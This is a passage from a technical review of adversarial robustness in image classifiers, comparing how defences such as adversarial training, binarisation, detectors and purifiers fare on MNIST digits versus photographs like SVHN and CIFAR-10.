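Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each filter could combine neighbouring pixels, but these three had only one nonzero weight each. They therefore acted as threshold filters, which discard small changes to black pixels. The rest of the network received three copies of the image, each with a different cut-off. A second network, trained from different random weights, learned the same kind of filters, as did Tramèr and Boneh's later ℓ∞-trained network. The first two networks also raised the final scores of some digits regardless of the image, perhaps because certain digits are easier to attack and the networks learned to predict them less readily.

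So a defence that looks like a general method for making networks robust had, on this image set, rediscovered something close to binarisation.

Mądry and colleagues tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. The binarised network's error rate was only 11.4%, which may be partly because its design is better and partly because the attack on it was weaker. A single cut-off filter, as in the hand-built models, protects only black pixels. If the attacker dims a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output of max(0, x − 0.3) still drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and PGD can follow the gradient. Full binarisation protects both black and white pixels, but it also blocks the gradient, which weakens attacks that rely on it.

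Two cut-offs together can protect both ends. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replaced a network's first layer with a fixed pair of filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). At ε = 0.3, later layers can subtract the second output from the first:

- For any pixel from 0 to 0.3, the difference is 0.
- For any pixel from 0.7 to 1, the difference is 0.4.
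- In between, it rises steadily from 0 to 0.4.

Attacked black and white pixels then look exactly like clean ones, as they do after binarisation. The network still has to learn the subtraction. Schmidt and colleagues came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1 using this layer and ordinary training on clean images. They conjecture that thresholding explains the success of many defences on MNIST.

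### Why black and white images need fewer examples

Schmidt and colleagues mainly studied how many training images a robust classifier needs. They compared two artificial two-class tasks that are equally easy without an attacker.

In the Gaussian task, each class has a template, θ for one and −θ for the other. An image is the template plus random noise in every one of its d pixels. The noise in a single pixel can be much larger than the template's value there, but the many pixels together still give the class away. One training image is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, any learning method does hardly better than guessing if its number of training images n satisfies

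n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

where c is a constant. A simple method succeeds with about ε²√d images times another constant, so the limit is nearly exact.

The proof uses the fact that, after a few noisy examples, the best estimate of the template has only small values at every pixel. If none of these values exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from a new image, which removes all the information the learner could use to tell the classes apart. With more training images, the values grow until some exceed ε and the attacker can no longer subtract the whole estimate.

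The Bernoulli task has the same structure, but every pixel is either −1 or +1 and matches the template with a probability slightly above one half. One training image is again enough for clean data, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. However, thresholding the pixels at 0 restores the original image after any perturbation smaller than 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on the usual pixel scale, so one training image is then enough for a robust classifier too.

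MNIST resembles the Bernoulli task, and the experiments agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that the fixed threshold layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed to reach a given accuracy under attack. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the layer helped only by removing the need to learn them. On CIFAR-10, similar filters made no significant difference.

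SVHN is a useful third case because its images are photographs of digits. As more of its 600,000-plus training images were used, clean accuracy levelled off long before accuracy under attack did. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes SVHN and CIFAR-10 as closer to the Gaussian task and MNIST as closer to the Bernoulli one. If digit recognition were inherently easy to defend, SVHN should have behaved more like MNIST. The comparison is imperfect because photographs of house numbers also contain blur, shadows and neighbouring digits.

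### Small changes that defeat the threshold

A solution that relies on pixels being black or white should fail when the attacker or the environment changes the image in some other way. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the researchers rotated each digit by 20° and then ran the same iterative attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the binarised network and the network of Mądry and colleagues. Without the attack, both misclassified fewer than 5% of the rotated digits, so rotation alone did not cause the drop. When the researchers also flipped five random pixels in each image, both networks' accuracy fell below 50%.

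Five pixels are 0.6% of the image, and a person would barely notice them. But flipping a pixel can change it by up to 1, which is far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and enough to cross any threshold. Both networks failed, and they had much the same weaknesses, even though one used a hand-written rule and the other had learned its defence from millions of attacked digits.

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) go further and state that such changes make the PGD-trained network worse than an undefended one. Their examples are rotation before an attack, five flipped pixels and a constant added to every pixel. The appendix they cite for rotation and flips does not support that comparison, because it gives no accuracy for an undefended network. Their claim about the added constant has better support.

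In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and scribbled lines, to the MNIST test digits. They chose corruptions that leave the digit readable, with no attacker involved, then tested an ordinary network and five models from the adversarial defence literature. The table compares the ordinary network with one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues.

| Test images | Ordinary network (%) | PGD-trained network (%) |
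|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Shot noise (faint random grain) | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Impulse noise (random black and white pixels) | 95.2 | 57.5 |
| Increased brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 |
| Inverted stripe down the middle | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Zigzag lines | 91.8 | 70.1 |
| Outlines only | 67.2 | 79.8 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 90.7 | 78.8 |

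Mu and Gilmer report slightly higher averages, 91.2% and 80.1%, because they include the clean images. With either set of averages, the defended network makes more than twice as many errors.

Brightness, impulse noise and fog account for about two-thirds of the gap. Brightness and fog lighten the black background, and once it rises above the cut-off, the filters pass it on as if it were ink. Two other adversarially trained networks did even worse on brightened digits, at 10.4% and 31.0%. Blur and faint grain, which mostly leave black pixels dark, did not especially harm the defended network. Mu and Gilmer give the same explanation, attributing the problem to thresholds near 0.5.

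Thresholding cannot explain all of these results. A capsule network, which has a different architecture and was not trained on attacked images, scored only 19.7% on brightened digits. ABS, the generative classifier of Schott and colleagues, scored 98.1% on brightened digits but 24.4% on digits with a stripe. The ordinary network and the PGD-trained one also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not be responsible for every lost point. Still, Mu and Gilmer note that earlier researchers found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted photographs. One would expect that result if the harmful shortcut exists only for digits.

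### Changing the pixels and keeping the task

All this suggests that pixel values matter, but MNIST is also an easier task than CIFAR-10. To separate the two explanations, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the images' pixel values without changing what the images show.

They begin with an artificial example in which the task could hardly be easier. Every image is a random point with d pixel values between 0 and 1. If the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5, a perfect classifier exists, and an attacker can fool it only when that pixel is within ε of 0.5. At ε = 0.1 this is 20% of the images. Now rearrange the images so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but its error under attack is at least

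1 − 1/(4dε²)

For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is 96.8%. The attacker can shift the sum by 78, while the sum of 784 random values is rarely more than about 25 from its average. Clean accuracy is perfect in both cases, so measuring it doesn't reveal the difference.

For the real images, Ding and colleagues made MNIST less black and white and CIFAR-10 more so. They smoothed each digit by averaging neighbouring pixels, then kept the brighter of the original and the averaged value, which gives the strokes a grey halo. For photographs they used a saturation formula:

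x̂ = ½ + ½·sign(2x − 1)·|2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.18 at p = 4 and 0.05 at p = 16, and the formula approaches binarisation as p goes to infinity. At p = 1 the same pixel moves towards the middle, to 0.42.

For each version of the images, they trained one network normally and another with PGD, then tested on the same version. With normal training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed up to p = 16. The PGD-trained networks changed a great deal at the usual budget of 8/255:

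| CIFAR-10 version | Clean accuracy, PGD training (%) | Attacked accuracy, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 2 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| Saturated, p = 16 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

At p = 1, accuracy under attack was only 33.0%. The photographs still showed the same ten classes, so most of the difficulty of defending this network came from the spread of pixel values. The PGD attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one might lower all these figures, but it would have to lower accuracy much more on the saturated images than on the others to close the 36-point gap.

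Smoothing the digits had an effect in the expected direction, but smaller than expected. Under attack at ε = 0.3, about 90% to 91% of predictions on the smoothed digits stayed the same, compared with roughly 95% for the original digits with slightly reduced contrast. The result for smoothed digits is still far from that for CIFAR-10. However, most of a smoothed digit is still solid black background, so the experiment only partly removes what makes MNIST special.

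A third pair of image sets gives the clearest separation. Ding and colleagues took Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and made a second version containing only the outlines an edge detector found.

| Images | Clean, normal training (%) | Clean, PGD training (%) | Attacked, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Outlines only | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

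The outlines are harder to classify because they contain less information, yet they are much easier to defend. Robustness therefore does not simply follow the difficulty of the task, and replacing MNIST with a harder set of black and white symbols may not make the robustness test any harder.

Certified results support the same conclusion, and weak attacks cannot explain them. On digits that Ding and colleagues had binarised in advance, a network had 97.65% clean accuracy and a provable error of at most 3.00% under attack. The same method could guarantee only 37.70% on ordinary MNIST. Binarising in advance makes defence easier than binarising after the attack does, because it leaves no grey pixels for the attacker to flip.

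Saturation helps, but the reason is less clear. Ding and colleagues tested two obvious explanations, and both failed. The first is that pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, in effect halving the attacker's search space about 3,000 times. But the differences in robustness remained when the attacker could push pixels below 0 and above 1. The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart. To test this, they reduced the contrast of original and binarised digits until the average distance between classes matched that of smoothed digits. At least 98.5% of predictions on the binarised digits were still unchanged under attack, compared with about 90% on the smoothed ones.

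Making images black and white also does not fully determine how easy they are to defend. Binarised MNIST and fully saturated CIFAR-10 needed different amounts of training data. Saturation eventually destroys information too, and at p = 64 and above even normal training lost accuracy. Even a slighter change, brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 as a different camera exposure might, considerably changed accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy under normal training stayed almost the same.

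### Keeping the pixels and changing the task

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) enlarged MNIST to the size and colour format of CIFAR-10 so that the same networks could learn either set from the same starting weights. They also blended digits and photographs in equal parts. One network had to name the digit in each blend, and another had to name the object, so the pixels were the same on average and only the task differed.

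The robustness score is accuracy under attack, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3, divided by clean accuracy. A score of 1 means the attack never lowers accuracy. Each figure below is the mean over 20 fully trained networks.

| Images and task | LeNet | ResNet50 | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, digits | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blended, objects | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
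| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Adding a photograph behind the digit lowered the score by about half in all three architectures. Switching the task from digits to objects on the blended images lowered it again, by a slightly smaller amount. So the task also affects the score. The saturation experiment could not show this because its task never changed.

The split between the two effects is only rough. Blending halves the contrast of the digit, which makes the same budget about twice as large relative to the strokes. It also removes the safety margin around the threshold. A threshold at 0.5 would still recover the clean digit, because white ink in a blend lies between 0.5 and 1 and black background between 0 and 0.5. But ink over a dark part of the photograph can be barely above 0.5, where a tiny change flips it. The first drop in the table therefore combines distraction, lower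 contrast and the loss of that margin.

Kunhardt and colleagues attacked only undefended networks and used only FGSM. Their scores also cover budgets up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the photographs' scores mostly reflect perturbations larger than those normally used. Their experiment supports the claim that both pixels and task affect how quickly an ordinary network fails, but it doesn't show how much a defence will achieve on either kind of image. The saturated photographs and the clothing outlines are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that pixel values can outweigh the difficulty of the task.

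### The binarisation baseline

Because rounding alone goes so far on MNIST, anyone testing an ℓ∞ defence on digits should run it as a baseline. The procedure is short:

1. Train an undefended network with the same architecture on binarised digits, and binarise every test image at 0.5 before classification.

2. Count the pixels within ε of 0.5 in each test image. These are the only ones the attacker can flip, and at ε = 0.3 there should be about 47 on average.

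3. Attack the threshold and the network together. PGD needs a straight-through gradient, as with any rounding. A search without gradients is also practical here. The attacker tries flipping each of the available pixels, keeps the flip that brings the network closest to an error, and repeats. With 47 pixels this takes at most 47 + 46 + … + 1 = 1,128 queries.

4. Run equally strong attacks on the new defence at the same budget, and compare the two worst-case accuracies.

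The published scores of 88.6% and 64% can't replace step 3 because they differ by almost 25 points at the same budget. Copying the lower score could make a mediocre defence look good, while copying the higher one could lead an evaluator to reject a decent defence.

If the new defence does not beat the binarisation baseline, its digit result is no evidence that it does more than apply a threshold. A defence that does beat the baseline may still have just learned a better threshold. Rotating the digits, flipping five pixels or adding 0.2 to every pixel before the attack will help show whether it has. The baseline is useful only under ℓ∞, because binarisation gave no protection in the ℓ2 test by Schott and colleagues.

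Pramanick and colleagues report an MNIST result for their denoiser but do not compare it with plain binarisation. At their budget of 0.2, an attacker can flip only the pixels between 0.3 and 0.7, so binarisation might have scored nearly as well on the same images. Checking this would take a few minutes.

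## Repeating the test on photographs

A defence may score well on digits because their pixels are black and white, so an evaluator has to repeat the test on photographs. The evaluator can retrain the defence on photographs to find out whether the method works there, or run an already trained defence on images unlike its training images to find out whether that particular defence can be reused.

Most published comparisons retrain the defence on photographs, often because there is no alternative. An adversarially trained digit classifier can only output digit labels, so it cannot classify pictures of frogs and trucks. A purifier is easier to reuse because it outputs a cleaned image that any classifier can take as input. Someone who downloads a trained purifier and puts it in front of their own classifier needs to know how well it works without retraining, which results from retrained purifiers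 do not show.

### The order of the image sets

Going straight from MNIST to ImageNet changes nearly everything at once, so a drop in accuracy would be hard to explain. It is better to change one or two things at a time:

| Step | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | The ten digits | Scans become colour photographs, with blur, shadows and neighbouring digits |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes | Digits become animals and vehicles |
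| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Image size and number of training images | 100 classes, with 500 training images each instead of 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 to ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds of object | Larger images and 1,000 classes |

CIFAR-100 is a companion set to CIFAR-10. It is optional, but it separates the effect of more classes from the effect of larger images.

The steps isolate these changes only if the rest of the test stays fixed. The usual budget falls from 0.3 on MNIST to 8/255 on SVHN, so the evaluator should also train and test on MNIST at 8/255. Enlarging the MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copying their grey values into three colour channels allows the same architecture throughout. The evaluator should at first leave out SVHN's large additional training set, because more data helps robustness. Some settings do have to change, such as random mirroring of training images, which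 is harmless for cats and trucks but makes digits such as 2 invalid.

The evaluator could divide the first step further by rendering the same digits on a computer in plain black and white, then with grey shading, then in colour on a textured background, and retraining the defence each time. The digit shapes stay identical, which is impossible when comparing MNIST with SVHN.

### Adversarial training on both kinds of image

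Mądry and colleagues applied the same method to the digits in MNIST and the photographs in CIFAR-10. They used a small network with two convolutional layers for the digits and a much larger one, a wide residual network, for the photographs. During training, the attacker took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 (%) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
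| Clean, ordinary training | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| Clean, PGD training | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| Strongest transferred attack | 95.4 | 64.2 |

The method works on photographs, since an undefended network of the same design had only 3.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. But it works much less well than on digits, even though the attacker's budget was almost ten times smaller. The true difference may be larger still, because the strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, while the one on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps from one. Mądry and colleagues tried other settings on CIFAR-10 and found no significant further drop in accuracy, but later attacks such as AutoAttack did not yet exist.

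Both networks classified every training image correctly under the PGD attack they trained against, so training worked as well on photographs as on digits. The robustness carried over less well to new photographs, with accuracy under the same attack about 7 points lower on test images than on training images for MNIST and 50 points lower for CIFAR-10. This agrees with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust classification needs many more examples when pixel values are spread out.

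Attacked accuracy on the training images is worth reporting because it can help diagnose low test accuracy. If it is low, the network may be too small or the training too short. If it is high but test accuracy is low, more varied training data will probably help more than further passes through the same images.

A larger network also helped, but not much. When Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, clean accuracy after PGD training rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 43.7% to 45.8%.

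Accuracy under attack has since improved. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reports 57.77% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, with 86.16% clean accuracy and no extra training images. AutoAttack is generally a harder test than 20 steps of PGD, so the improvement is probably larger than the 12 points between the two figures. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) quotes 60.05% for another adversarially trained network, which may have benefited from extra data. Even at 60%, an attacker can fool the network on four photographs in ten, with changes far smaller than the MNIST network usually withstands.

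### House numbers under the same budget

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in both its images and its task, so the results so far do not show whether the images or the task causes the difficulty. Zhong retrained one defence on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested each version at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which helps separate the two effects.

The defence is a form of adversarial training with a new loss function. The loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for the largest change an attacker can cause in the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores. A network can lower the second term only by giving similar scores to an image and to every perturbed version of it. TRADES, which Zhong used for comparison, uses a similar idea. Training for both methods took 400 passes through the data against 10-step PGD. Each result is the average of three runs.

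In the table, the first number in a network's name is its number of layers, and the second is how many times wider the network is than a standard design.

| Image set | Network | Clean, new loss (%) | AutoAttack, new loss (%) | AutoAttack, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Wide ResNet-34-20 | 93.98 | 58.13 | 57.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.59 | 57.41 | 56.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 86.16 | 57.77 | 57.05 |
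| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 63.10 | 31.05 | 29.93 |

With the same architecture, clean accuracy is more than 8 points higher on the digits in SVHN than on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but accuracy under attack is almost the same. Accuracy under attack is 62% of clean accuracy on SVHN and 67% on CIFAR-10, so by that measure the digit task is harder to defend.

The large drop comes between MNIST and SVHN. Mądry and colleagues' small network had 89.3% accuracy on scanned digits at ε = 0.3, while Zhong's much larger network had 58.13% on photographed digits at about a tenth of that ε. The attacks differed, but a stronger attack is unlikely to account for the 31-point drop, since the MNIST network kept 88% accuracy under Schott and colleagues' wide range of attacks.

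Low contrast may be part of the reason. On MNIST, ink and paper usually differ by 1, the full range of pixel values. If a faded house number differs from the wall behind it by only 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lighten one and darken the other until they differ by 0.037. A budget that looks small across the whole image set can therefore be large for a particular photograph. Neighbouring digits may also matter, because the attacker can try to make the network read one of them instead. Both explanations could apply even if the defence has no fault, and an evaluator could check both by comparing high-contrast and low-contrast house numbers.

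The last two rows show the effect of going from ten classes to 100 with the same network. Clean accuracy falls by 23 points and accuracy under attack by almost 27. Part of this drop must come from having only a tenth as many training images per class.

Zhong's loss beats TRADES under attack in every row, across all three sets. The evidence for an advantage is weak on SVHN, where the lead is only 0.29 points and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.12 and 0.19.

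### A comparison of attacks without a defence

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* covers MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it tests only undefended networks. The researchers took three networks that others had trained on ImageNet, continued training them on each new image set, and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and random noise. The results can show how easily ordinary networks fail on each kind of image, but not whether a defence that works on one kind also works on another.

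They are not reliable even for that. The study gives only the highest and lowest accuracy over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, with these results for a ResNet-50 network:

| Image set | Clean (%) | Lowest to highest under PGD (%) | Lowest to highest under random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.50 | 31.89 to 58.98 | 7.31 to 73.63 |
| SVHN | 95.26 | 34.18 to 66.41 | 65.09 to 71.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 23.20 to 49.39 | 40.32 to 51.15 |

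A budget of 0.5 should reduce accuracy on MNIST to about 10%, but accuracy under PGD never fell below 31.89%. Random noise lowered accuracy to 7.31%, although a gradient attack should do more damage than noise. A change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one grey level, yet accuracy on MNIST under PGD never exceeded 58.98%. The attack code or the pixel scale may be wrong. For another network, the noise and FGSM figures match to two decimal places on both SVHN and CIFAR-100.

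Because of these faults, an evaluator should not use the PGD figures to rank the image sets or to choose a network. By those figures, SVHN would be slightly easier to defend than MNIST.

### Ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Detectors provide a broader comparison because a single pair of researchers tested many of them with the same attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered three kinds of attacker:

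- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but does not have its parameters or the exact training data.

Carlini and Wagner used a targeted minimum-norm attack under ℓ2, so their main result is the average length of the perturbation the attacker needs. On an undefended MNIST network, the average was 2.05. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes, preferably large enough for a person to notice.

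To attack a classifier and a detector together, they combined them into one network with an extra class meaning "adversarial". Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when the image looks suspicious. The combined network G keeps the classifier's scores for the ordinary classes and gives the extra class the score

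G(x)ₑ = (D(x) + 1) · max over i of Z(x)ᵢ

As long as the highest classifier score is positive, G chooses the extra class exactly when D(x) is above zero. An attacker who makes G choose an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. This means any gradient attack on a classifier can also be used against the classifier and detector together.

The table lists the ten methods. Distances are for perfect-knowledge attackers, and detection rates for zero-knowledge ones.

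| What the detector does | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | Distance rises to 2.26 | Distance rises by less than 5% |
| Runs a second network on the image | Distance rises to 2.31 | Distance rises by less than 5% |
| Runs a second network on the classifier's inner layers | Designed for photographs | Distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Looks for unusual principal components in the image | Detects only zero-knowledge attacks | Finds no difference |
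| Gives the classifier only the main principal components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network | Not tested |
| Checks principal components of the inner layers | Detects 62%, with 37% false alarms | Detects 56%, with 40% false alarms |
| Compares whole sets of images statistically | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images |
| Measures similarity to training images (kernel density) | Distance rises to 3.81 | Useless |
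| Repeats the classification with random units switched off (dropout) | Distance rises to 3.68 | Distance rises about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blurs the image before classification | Distance does not rise | No separate figure |

On MNIST, some methods forced noticeably larger changes, and at a distance of 3.81 people begin to see that something is wrong. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could evade every detector they tested with changes too small to see. Results were similar for attackers with limited knowledge. For the first method in the table, they trained one copy of the defended network on half of the MNIST training images, attacked it, and tried the results on a second copy trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 in the same experiment without the defence.

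#### Why two detectors worked only on digits

The first of these uses principal components, which are patterns of pixels calculated from the training images. Any image is a weighted sum of these patterns, and the training images vary least along the last ones. The detector's designers had noticed that the last components have much larger weights in adversarial digits than in clean ones.

Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around MNIST digits. The makers of the dataset centred each digit in a larger black square, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels. Ordinary attacks change them slightly, and the detector picks up those changes. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the later components unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and on them the detector found no difference between clean and attacked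 images. The format of MNIST can therefore produce a good result in this way too, separately from the effect of binarisation.

Kernel density estimation compares an image with the training images that have the label the classifier gave it. It compares them in the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class should be close together, and flags an image that is far from the rest. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the photographs they came from, so no threshold could have made the detector work. Carlini and Wagner think the detector did better on MNIST because it behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier. That fits the results of Schott and colleagues, in which nearest neighbours resisted ℓ2 attacks on digits far better than an undefended network did.

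#### Why dropout did better on photographs

The dropout detector runs the classifier 30 times with different random units switched off and flags an image if the answers vary too much. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack, which used the combined network G. They would have reported that the defence worked if they had stopped there. The detector measures variation in probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, and gradient descent works poorly with such large changes. For a second attack, they took several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one perturbation that fooled them all. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

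The same detector increased the required distance 1.8 times on MNIST and about five times on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a perturbation that works on many random copies has to be as general as one that transfers between separately trained networks. Transferable perturbations are about four times as long as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, but only about 2.5 times as long on MNIST, based on Carlini and Wagner's figures of 5.1 and 2.05.

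Carlini and Wagner still considered the defence inadequate, because a change with an ℓ2 distance of 1.1 is invisible on CIFAR-10 photographs. The defence would look better by present conventions, since 1.1 is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But they used targeted attacks, which usually need larger changes than untargeted ones, and newer attacks may find smaller changes. Anyone reviving the method would need to repeat the test before relying on the 1.1 figure.

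### Certified training and generative classifiers

Certified training has an advantage in comparisons between image sets because a weak attack cannot inflate certified accuracy. But each proof covers only one network, one perturbation budget and one set of images, so the evaluator has to recalculate all the bounds after retraining on photographs.

The proofs may also be harder to complete on photographs. Ding and colleagues could prove far more about binarised digits than about ordinary ones, which differ mainly in having grey edges on their strokes. Most photographs contain far more intermediate pixel values. A low certified accuracy on photographs can therefore mean that the network is weak, that the calculated bounds are loose, or both.

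Running a strong attack on the same network helps to show whether certified accuracy fell because the network became less robust or because the proof became looser. Suppose a certified defence has 90% certified and 93% attacked accuracy on digits, but 30% and 60% on photographs. The network is clearly less robust on photographs, since attacked accuracy fell by 33 points. But its robust accuracy lies somewhere between the certified and attacked figures, and the gap between them grew from 3 points to 30, so part of the 60-point drop in certified accuracy may come from the proof. If attacked accuracy had fallen to 32%, nearly all of that drop would be due to the network.

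Generative classifiers can perform poorly on photographs even without an attack. In the preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment by Schott and colleagues, analysis by synthesis had only 54% clean accuracy. An attack could only have lowered that figure, which was already below the 57% that Zhong's adversarially trained networks keep under AutoAttack, so there was no need to test one.

The method also needs more computation as the number of classes grows. It makes 8,000 tries per class, which is 80,000 for a digit and would be 8 million for an ImageNet photograph. The larger pictures would add to the computation. A better generative model might raise clean accuracy, but it would probably make each try slower.

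An evaluator should measure clean accuracy on photographs first, which takes one pass through the test images. If it is already below a standard defence's accuracy under attack, the evaluator can postpone the attacks that need more computation until the classifier improves.

### Trained purifiers on new images

Chen and Lu tested whether trained purifiers work on image sets other than the one they learned from. They compared three main designs:

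- DiffPure adds random noise to the image, which should drown the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. A diffusion model is a generative network that produces images by gradually removing noise.
- DISCO learns to turn attacked images back into clean ones, working from the details around each pixel.
- MAEP, which Chen and Lu propose, does the same but hides half of each training image, so that the network also has to fill in the missing parts.

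For each test set, they used the same classifier with two versions of the purifier, one trained on the same image set as the classifier and one trained on the other CIFAR set. They tested both with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Test images | Purifier | Clean, same set (%) | Clean, other set (%) | Attacked, same set (%) | Attacked, other set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.58 | 94.50 | 89.45 | 69.00 |
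| CIFAR-10 | DISCO | 89.26 | 89.78 | 85.33 | 87.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAEP | 92.30 | 91.58 | 88.73 | 84.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 61.98 | 81.00 | 61.19 | 40.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISCO | 69.78 | 72.50 | 76.91 | 69.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAEP | 73.67 | 75.37 | 76.22 | 68.75 |

DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell by more than 20 points in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other two defences lost at most 8 points, and DISCO gained 2 on CIFAR-10. Chen and Lu's text describes DiffPure's fall from 89.45% to 69.00% as a move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but their table shows the reverse. The table must be right, because the undefended CIFAR-100 classifier was only 81.66% accurate on clean images.

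Chen and Lu argue that a diffusion model pulls every image towards the kind of images in its training set, which harms images of another kind. To test this with a milder change, they gave ImageNet photographs the colours of other photographs without altering their contents. The diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on the recoloured images as MAEP did.

That explanation does not fit DiffPure's clean accuracy in the table, which rose when the purifier was trained on the other CIFAR set. It reached 94.50% on CIFAR-10 and 81.00% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as with no purifier (94.78% and 81.66%). It looks more as if the purifier changed the images too little, as it would at a lower noise setting, and so removed less of the perturbation. The sample may also have been small, since all four of DiffPure's figures for the other set are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200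 images. The margin of error would then be about 6 or 7 points, still much less than the drop under attack.

The other two purifiers transferred surprisingly well from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. At 4/255, MAEP had 70.62% accuracy under attack after training on CIFAR-10 and 73.94% after training on ImageNet. For DISCO, the figures were 69.12% and 70.44%. So a purifier trained only on 32 by 32 pixel images can remove perturbations from much larger photographs almost as well as one trained on them.

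However, the attacker in all these tests did not know about the purifier. Chen and Lu chose this setting deliberately and call it practical, but their results suggest that it makes for a weak test. The DISCO and MAEP purifiers trained on CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones, which would not happen under a competent attack.

The results therefore apply only to attackers who ignore the purifier, and an adaptive attack on the purifier and classifier together could give very different figures. They also cover only purifiers trained on one set of photographs and used on another. A purifier trained on MNIST would probably do badly on any of these sets, because it could learn to restore digits by pushing every pixel towards black or white, which would ruin a photograph.

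### Digits as a first filter

Many researchers would accept that success on digits proves little, but still use digits to discard bad ideas. They reason that MNIST is easier to defend than photographs. Most of its pixels are far from any sensible threshold, robust training needs fewer examples, and even an undefended network withstands larger perturbations. A method that fails on MNIST is therefore unlikely to succeed on photographs. Testing on digits also takes less computation. Mądry and colleagues point out that adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With 40 steps, that is a factor of 41, which is tolerable for a small digit network but not for a large ImageNet one.

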